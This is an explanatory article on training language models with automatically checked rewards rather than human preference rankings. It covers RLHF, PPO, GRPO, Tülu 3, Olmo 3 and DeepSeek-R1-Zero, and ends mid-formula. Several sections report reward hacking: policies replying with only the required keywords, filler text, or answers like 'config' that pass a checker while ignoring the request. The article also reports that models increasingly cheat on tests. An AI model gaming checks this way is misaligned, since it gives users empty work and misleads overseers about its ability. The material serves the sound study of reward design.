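# Training language models with automatically checked rewards instead of human preference rankings

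## From human rankings to automatic checks

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. This makes it fluent, but it still doesn't reliably follow instructions or do arithmetic correctly, so developers train it further. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model's responses are scored and its weights are updated to make high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the score, for instance by comparing an answer with a known answer or by running code against tests. RLVR takes nearly all its methods from RLHF, and much of its appeal comes from RLHF's weaknesses.

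### Fitting a reward model to rankings

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the best-known version of RLHF. They turned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

- About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
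- Contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts. The team trained a reward model on these rankings.
- On 31,000 prompts with no human labels, the policy (the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt) generated responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning raised the scores.

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so rankings are a cheap way to collect comparisons. Getting from pairs to a single number per response takes an assumption about how preferences arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

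$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means the rater picks $y_1$ about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a next-token prediction. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to minimise

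$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Only differences matter. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So no particular score means "wrong". The reward model can place a response above or below its rivals, and all of them may be false.

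Training on human rankings worked well for its purpose. Raters preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### The policy gradient

The reinforcement learning step needs a rule for turning scores into weight updates. For a single prompt $x$, the policy $\pi_\theta$ earns an expected reward of

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

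Only the probabilities depend on the weights. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, it follows that $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, but the right-hand side is an average, so a few samples can estimate it. Each update pushes up the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. The update uses the reward only as a multiplier and never differentiates it, so the reward can come from a neural network, a person or a program that outputs 0 or 1. The same training code can therefore be used for both RLHF and RLVR.

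The estimate is noisy, and subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward makes it less so. The subtraction does no harm on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting a baseline from the reward can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the policy gradient. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, currently picks response A or B with equal probability, and earns 101 for A and 100 for B. The gradient of the log-probability is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. Without a baseline, a sample of A gives an update of $+50.5$ and a sample of B gives $-50$. These average to the correct value of $+0.25$, but estimating it accurately would take a great many samples. With a baseline of 100.5, both samples give exactly $+0.25$.

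Reward minus baseline is the advantage, meaning how much better a response did than expected. One simple baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If one of four sampled answers is right and right answers earn 1, the right one gets an advantage of $+1$ and the others $-1/3$ each. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. (GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, uses a close relative of this baseline.)

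### PPO and the KL penalty

Generating responses takes time, so developers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the batch comes from a policy that no longer quite exists. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, corrects for this with the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta(a \mid s) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$, the new probability of a token $a$ after the text $s$ divided by its probability when the batch was generated. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising

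$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\Big]$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. In PPO the baseline inside $A$ usually comes from yet another network, which predicts the reward to come at each token.

When a token has a positive advantage, the objective rises with the token's probability until the token is 20% more likely than it was. Beyond that point the clipped term is the smaller of the two, so the objective is flat and there is no incentive to raise the probability further on this batch. For a token with a negative advantage, the objective becomes flat once the token is 20% less likely. If an update has gone the wrong way, for example by making a token with a negative advantage 30% more likely, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the full corrective gradient remains.

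Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged $-0.39$, because on one task training left the policy worse than random.

Clipping limits each step, but many small steps can still carry a policy a long way. RLHF therefore adds a KL penalty, which charges the policy for drifting from the model it started as. Ouyang and colleagues trained on

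$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalised. The penalty was meant to stop the policy from over-optimising the reward model.

### How a learned reward fails

Human rankings cost money, and each additional one helps less. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the policy may move, measured in KL divergence. When the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, increasing it from a thousand to a million raises the gain by only about 40%.

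Raters also disagree with one another. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on their choices predicted those choices about equally well. Random disagreement mostly slows learning, but a consistent bias is worse because the reward model learns it. If raters slightly favour answers that confirm what they already believe, training rewards agreement and the policy gradually becomes sycophantic. A bias towards length has been documented, and Lambert notes that early RLHF made responses longer with marginal gains in preference.

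Even a perfectly consistent rater would not prevent over-optimisation, in which a policy's score keeps rising after the policy has stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans to label 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. When the team then trained policies against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

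With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above). The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and training beyond that point does damage. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

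The gold model labelled every pair without noise, so rater error cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues also calculated that if a proxy were the true score plus well-behaved random noise, the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. The proxy must therefore be wrong in particular places, and optimisation leads the policy to them. The KL penalty did not help much. In these experiments the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like stopping early, though the team warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods.

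### Reward hacking in general

Hand-written rewards fail in the same way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets that kept reappearing. It caught fire and rammed other boats, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

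The usual name for this is reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A proxy reward can be hacked if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, the robot cannot hack it through its choice of rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2).

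The main theorem is that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. This follows because $J$, as defined above, is linear in the policy's probabilities. If two non-constant linear functions rank policies differently, some change in those probabilities raises one and lowers the other. Useful unhackable proxies do exist over a finite list of policies, subject to a side condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds as a correction. But gradient training adjusts probabilities continuously, so the theorem about all policies is more relevant than the finite result.

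Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, because it counts a harmful improvement that exists anywhere, even one that training may never come near. Laidlaw and colleagues give a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that is best by the proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. Most of the literature on language models uses "reward hacking" more casually, to mean gaining reward through a flaw in the check instead of doing the task.

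### Replacing the reward model with a check

A verifiable reward is a score that a program, called a verifier, computes by testing whether a response is correct. The score is typically 1 if the response passes and 0 if it does not. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, separates answer checkers, which extract a final answer and compare it with a reference, from execution-based checkers, which run a program against tests or put a proof through a proof-checking system. It also includes language models that judge a response against a reference, which is a much broader use of the word "verifier". A verifiable reward does not require a single reference answer, since many different programs can pass the same tests.

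Lambert gives the example "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The answer is 77. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box, a short text pattern extracts the contents, and the reward is 1 if they equal 77. The table shows how both methods score four possible responses. The reward-model scores are invented, and each advantage is the score minus the average of its column.

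| Response | Reward-model score | RLHF advantage | Check | RLVR advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the eight primes, adds them correctly, boxes 77 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Just as tidy, but counts 1 as a prime and boxes 78 | 1.6 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Leaves out 2 and 7, counts 9 as a prime, boxes 77 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Correct working, ends with "seventy-seven" and no box | 1.6 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |

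RLHF makes the wrong total of 78 slightly more likely, because the response is well written and the reward model did not detect the error. The automatic check detects it, but gives full reward to the third response, whose two mistakes cancel out, and penalizes the fourth, which is correct.

### Two kinds of verifier error

The third and fourth rows are the two ways a verifier can fail. An accepted error, or false positive, passes the check without doing the intended task. A rejected correct answer is a false negative. *Checking the Checkers* defines their rates as

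$$\rho^+ = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad \rho^- = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{correct}).$$

Both depend on what counts as correct. The third response is fine if the goal is only the number 77, but it is an accepted error if the goal is sound reasoning.

Random checking errors would do little lasting harm. If a checker accepted wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejected right ones with probability $\rho^-$, the expected reward would be $\rho^+$ for a wrong answer and $1 - \rho^-$ for a right one. The constant $\rho^+$ drops out of the expected policy gradient, as a baseline does, so the gradient keeps its direction but is multiplied by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. With 5% of wrong answers accepted and 20% of right ones rejected, the gradient would be three quarters as large as it would be without errors.

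*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) stresses, however, that real verifiers fail systematically, on particular kinds of answer, rather than at random. It cites findings that the pattern of false positives matters more than their overall rate and can lead to anything from a plateau to collapse. It also describes a way to find errors without a human judge, by rewriting the reference answer in an equivalent form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. If the verifier rejects the rewritten answer, the rejection must be a false negative.

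A verifier that accepts wrong answers is more dangerous than one that rejects correct ones. A policy that answers correctly 60% of the time and otherwise fails the check would score 60%, while a policy that always gives one wrong answer the verifier accepts would score 100% without ever being right. Rejecting correct answers wastes training signal and can steer the policy towards a narrow style, but if the verifier makes only this kind of error, a policy that earns full reward is still right every time.

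Checkers that reject fewer correct answers tend to accept more wrong ones, and vice versa. *TinyV* (2025) traces most correct mathematics answers marked wrong to ordinary words in the answer or the reference, which rule-based checkers cannot match. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as the policy gets stronger. It also found that model-based verifiers were more accurate on a fixed set of responses, but easier to hack once a policy trained against them.

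Lambert argues that most RLVR set-ups need no reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation in mathematics and code, and he notes that many reasoning recipes switch off the KL penalty altogether. His view seems right for mathematics problems whose answer is a single boxed integer, but it is harder to accept for software, where a handful of tests stands in for everything a program should do. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, though the evidence is mixed on whether they cheat more often.

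### Forerunners and current practice

In the mid-2010s, researchers were already training translation and summarisation systems with automatic scores as rewards. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an output shares with a human-written reference. These scores are a poor measure of correctness, since a good translation may share few words with the reference. Later methods checked correctness itself. Lambert lists STaR (2022) and TRICE (2023), which used known answers to improve a model's written reasoning, and several projects that trained models on the results of running code. The Tülu 3 project introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in 2024.

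Automatic checks have not replaced human rankings. Lambert writes that reasoning models trained with a great deal of RLVR "still utilize large amounts of RLHF", and current recipes run the two in sequence along with ordinary fine-tuning on examples. Rankings remain useful because many of the requests people send are hard to score automatically. In the InstructGPT data, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of prompts, while classification and question answering, the easiest kinds to score automatically, made up about 18%. No program can check whether a short story is good, so for requests like that developers still rely on preference data or, more recently, on written rubrics that another model applies.

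## Tülu 3: an answer check in place of a reward model

Tülu 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Ai2 released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in November 2024, along with the training data and code, and a version with 405 billion the following January. All three started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Ai2 introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for the stage that used the answer check. This was the last of three training stages, so its effect can be separated from that of the other two.

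### Fine-tuning, preferences, then checks

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

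This is the reward-model loss from the previous section, except that a response's score is now how much more likely the policy has become to produce it. The Tülu 3 team got most of these preferences by having another language model rate the responses, so human raters already played little part before RLVR began.

The third stage was RLVR. The team used PPO with a KL penalty, as in RLHF, but replaced the reward model's score with

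$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the response passes the check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The team still trained a reward model and used its weights to initialise PPO's value network, which predicts future reward.

### What the checks test

The RLVR stage used about 30,000 prompts. Roughly a quarter were grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and another quarter were competition problems from MATH. The rest were ordinary instructions with checkable constraints added.

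For GSM8K, the verifier compares the last number in the response with the known answer. If the answer is 18, a response ending "she pays 18 dollars" passes, while one ending "she pays 18 dollars for 3 tickets" fails because the last number is 3. Training therefore rewards the policy for ending its response with the answer. Answers in MATH can be fractions or algebraic expressions, so the verifier has to find the final expression and put it in a standard form before comparing.

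The constraints came from IFEval, a benchmark for following precise instructions. As Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, IFEval has 25 constraint templates, and a short Python function can check each one. For "answer with at least 300 words", the function counts the words in the response and checks that there are at least 300. For "include the keyword *shoulder*", another function searches the response for that word. Neither function needs the rest of the user's request as input.

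### Results

The table gives scores for the 8-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's response over a reference model's, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Benchmark | After DPO | After RLVR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | +3.3 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | +1.7 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | +1.3 |
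| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 34.5 | +1.0 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 68.2 | −0.5 |
| Safety average | 87.2 | 85.5 | −1.7 |

All three targeted skills improved slightly. IFEval has 541 prompts, so its 1.3-point gain is about seven prompts. The DPO stage had produced much larger gains, raising GSM8K from 76.2 to 84.3 and IFEval from 72.8 to 81.1. The safety score fell by as much as the MATH score rose. None of the checks covered safety, so only the KL penalty limited changes in that behaviour.

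The IFEval gain is also narrow, because the training constraints came from the benchmark's own templates. Pyatkin and colleagues built a second benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The final Tülu 3 model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench.

The gains from RLVR were smaller at 70 billion parameters. At 405 billion, according to Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025), RLVR improved MATH scores more than at either smaller size. But the team had also changed the training data, so it's unclear how much of the larger gain came from scale. The team found that the largest model did better when trained on MATH alone than on a combination of GSM8K and IFEval prompts, whereas the smaller models had benefited from variety. The run used 256 GPUs and ended when the team reached its compute limit, while MATH performance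 was still rising.

### Checks against learned scores

The Tülu 3 team also tested adding the reward model's score to the verifiable reward. The verifiable reward alone did better, and the reward model's score seemed mostly to add noise. This makes sense for arithmetic, where the verifier already determines whether an answer is right. Adding a preference score can only separate correct responses by style or give some credit to wrong ones.

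Over-optimisation still occurred without a reward model. When the team weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all the benchmarks fell. Gao and colleagues had traced a similar decline to errors in the reward model, but here the policy could lose skills that no verifier measured, even if the verifier graded every answer correctly.

Pyatkin and colleagues kept the check and compared two ways of training a model with it, both starting from the Tülu 3 DPO model. For DPO, they sampled responses from five existing models and paired responses that met every constraint with responses that missed at least one. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded the policy's own responses with their constraint functions. Reinforcement learning reached 89.7 on IFEval. DPO reached 79.7, slightly below the starting model's score. One reason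 is that the five models tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones, which left few useful pairs. On IFBench, reinforcement learning scored 30.6 and DPO 29.3, so most of reinforcement learning's advantage was on familiar constraints.

### Constraint met, request ignored

An appendix to the Tülu 3 paper shows that a model trained to follow instructions under a weak KL penalty could earn full reward without answering the question. Several of the prompts ask for the length of a pen in centimetres and add a constraint. When told to include the keywords "timberlike" and "unconnectedly", the model replied with only those two words. When told that the letter *e* should appear 14 times, it wrote fourteen *e*'s separated by commas.

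With a penalty ten times as strong, the model went back to discussing pens. On the letter prompt, it estimated 15 centimetres and added that the letter *e* appeared 14 times (it appears 15 times). The stronger penalty reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the constraint was five paragraphs separated by dividers, both versions wrote "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on, with no content.

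Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 DPO model harder on constraints, using GRPO. They added 29 new constraint types to IFEval's 25 and put several in each prompt. The model's score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2. In one of their examples, the model had to say what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit, using at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. It filled its response with the keywords in bold, over and over.

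Their remedy was to bring back a reward model. If $V$ is the reward from the constraint checks and $S$ the score from a general preference model, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. If meeting the constraint is worth 1, a good answer that meets it earns 2, keyword spam earns 0.5, and a good answer that misses it earns 0. Spam still earns more than a good answer that misses the constraint, but it no longer ties with a good answer that meets it.

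AlpacaEval 2 recovered to 31.6. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the loss in instruction following as slight, which is fair for IFEval, at 86.1, but less fair for IFBench, which dropped to 30 and lost most of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints. The result is compatible with the Tülu 3 finding that reward-model scores were unhelpful, because a correct answer is nearly the whole task in arithmetic, while a word-count check doesn't test whether the response answers the request at all.

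### How Olmo 3 changed the recipe

Ai2's next major recipe was for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept the three stages but changed what happened in each. For the reasoning models, the preference stage no longer involved any ranking. The team took the preferred response from Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, and the rejected one from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, and assumed that the larger model's response was better. Further training to imitate the larger model's responses lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

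The RLVR stage grew to about 105,000 prompts. It had about 30,000 prompts each for mathematics and instruction following, and the team added 23,000 coding problems and 21,000 chat prompts. They checked the code by running tests, while a judge model scored the chat responses between 0 and 1, sometimes against a reference answer.

The team also replaced PPO with a version of GRPO, which needs no value network, and dropped the KL penalty. It discarded any group of responses that all earned the same reward. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it sampled eight responses to each prompt in advance and removed prompts that the model solved more than five times. Reasoning made responses long, averaging over 10,000 tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, generating them took about five times as much compute as updating the weights.

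With one run per recipe, the smaller model's average benchmark score was 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning. Adding DPO, using preference pairs that no human had ranked, raised it to 72.7. Adding RLVR instead raised it to 71.9, and adding both in sequence raised it to 74.1, so preference training and answer checks were partly complementary. RLVR helped most clearly with following precise instructions. The smaller reasoning model's IFEval score rose from 75.9 after DPO to 88.2 in the final version, and its IFBench score rose from 28.3 to 41.6.

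Ettinger and colleagues report that dropping the KL penalty did not cause over-optimisation. When they trained on IFEval constraints alone, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose, as in the earlier work. With the mixed data, IFEval scores improved about as much and AlpacaEval scores stayed high. They credit the judge's reward on chat prompts with keeping responses well formed.

### Restoring the request to the reward

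Mixing the data did not solve the whole problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared each of three released Olmo 3 models with its DPO version on IFBench. Programs checked the constraints, and judge models rated how well each response answered the request. In all three pairs, the RLVR model met more constraints, but the judges rated its answers lower.

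The two findings are compatible. Olmo 3 used the chat judge on chat prompts and the constraint functions on constraint prompts. A model could therefore learn to chat well and still neglect the request whenever it came with a checkable constraint. AlpacaEval would probably miss this because it doesn't add such constraints to its prompts. The pattern isn't confined to small open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, but when Yoon and colleagues added a requirement that the response contain exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The judges' average rating fell from 9.33 out of 10 to 2.00.

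Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify the missing part of the reward. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and a response $y$,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid x, y)\, p(y \mid x).$$

The constraint check stands in for the first factor, but the reward has no term for the second, which is how plausible the response would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. For example, a small model trained on constraint checks was asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. It answered "config", which passed the check but is a very unlikely answer to a request to explain code.

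Rewarding plausibility directly created a new hack. The policy learned to write long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. Average response length went from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. So Yoon and colleagues set limits in both directions, in a method they call CALIF. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it. They then compute the average log-probability per token of both answers, given the request alone, and call these $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. Normally $\ell_0$ is the lower. A new response with average log-probability $\ell$ earns

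- the fraction of constraints it meets, if $\ell < \ell_0$;
- the same fraction plus a bonus of 0.1, if $\ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1$ and it meets at least one constraint;
- nothing, if $\ell > \ell_1$.

Even a bonus of 0.1 can matter because GRPO compares responses within a group. If every response in the group meets all its constraints, only the bonus distinguishes them.

Yoon and colleagues tested CALIF on the Tülu 3 8B DPO model and on two small Qwen3 models, running each Qwen3 model with and without written reasoning. A judge model rated quality from 1 to 10. The averages over these five settings follow.

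| | Constraints met (IFBench) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Constraint checks alone | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

CALIF loses more than half of the gain in constraints met, though part of that gain came from responses like "config". Training with checks alone also lowered the quality rating by 1.26 points on average where the model had met the constraint both before and after training.

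A stronger KL penalty could not match CALIF. On the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to preserve answer quality raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.2 to 23.0, while CALIF reached 28.8. Adding reward from a larger judge model produced slightly higher quality ratings than CALIF, but the judge's reward and the final ratings used the same prompt, which favours that method.

CALIF's limits come from the starting model's own responses, so it works only if that model already answers requests well. Because Tülu 3's starting model came from preference training, the improved reward's standard for a good answer still comes from the stage before RLVR.

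## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning trained on right and wrong answers

Tülu 3 used answer checks last, after two other kinds of training, and they added a few points. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used them straight after pretraining, with no example solutions to imitate and no preference data. Its model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from solving about one in six problems in a hard school mathematics competition to solving more than three quarters. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 along with DeepSeek-R1, a more usable model trained in more stages, and *Nature* published a revised version of the paper that September. Lambert counts R1 and OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, as the first models to use this kind of training successfully. On the same mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%.

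### Training from rewards alone

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had so far learned only to predict text. A short template told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Two rewards with equal weight then scored each response:

- The accuracy reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. For mathematics, a rule compared the boxed answer with a reference. For programming, the verifier ran the code against test cases.
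- The format reward went to responses that kept their reasoning inside the tags.

Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The team suspected that human-written solutions would limit the model, since they often leave out the steps where a person checks or reconsiders. DeepSeek's reasoning questions covered mathematics, programming, multiple-choice science and logic puzzles. The team excluded mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

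Guo and colleagues also decided against a neural reward model for reasoning tasks, because they had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes compute and complicates the pipeline. In an example from an appendix, a learned helpfulness reward kept rising during training while the policy's performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming-competition site, fell. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured, but here it appeared in an independent test of programming skill.

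### What changed during training

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled responses per question. The run lasted 10,400 steps and took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. The team puts the cost at roughly $202,000, not counting the base model. The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with numerical answers. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the team took the most common of several answers to each problem. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

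Responses grew steadily longer, although the team did not reward length. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. A response that hits the limit before giving its answer scores zero, so the old limit had probably caused the model to fail some problems.

The style of the reasoning changed too. The team counted ten words associated with second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. Some of that rise may come from longer responses, but "wait" was nearly absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. One intermediate version of the model interrupted an equation to write, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

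The pretraining data for R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) reports that, before reinforcement learning, the base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some of its answers to 500 MATH questions. R1-Zero did so more often, but responses with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

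The finished model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the two main languages of its pretraining data. Nothing in the reward discouraged this, because a solution in two languages can still end in the right number. Training also made R1-Zero worse at following precise instructions, a skill that none of its rewards measured. It scored 46.6 on IFEval, the test of this skill that Tülu 3 had trained for, while the base model scored 58.6.

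### The GRPO objective

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced in February 2024. PPO uses a value network to predict future reward. This network is usually about as large as the policy, and future reward is especially hard to predict in long reasoning because the model may later retract what it wrote first. GRPO drops the value network and compares each response with other responses to the same prompt.

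GRPO originally used a learned reward model rather than an answer check, so it doesn't depend on verifiable rewards, although it became the standard way to train on them. DeepSeek used this original version to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 46.8% to 51.7%. One argument for comparing responses in groups was that reward models are themselves trained on comparisons.

For a prompt $x$, the old policy samples $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO then maximises

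$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. The clipped term is PPO's, but every token in a response now has the same advantage $A_i$. The last term is the KL penalty,

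$$D_{i,t}=u-\log u-1,\qquad u=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}.$$

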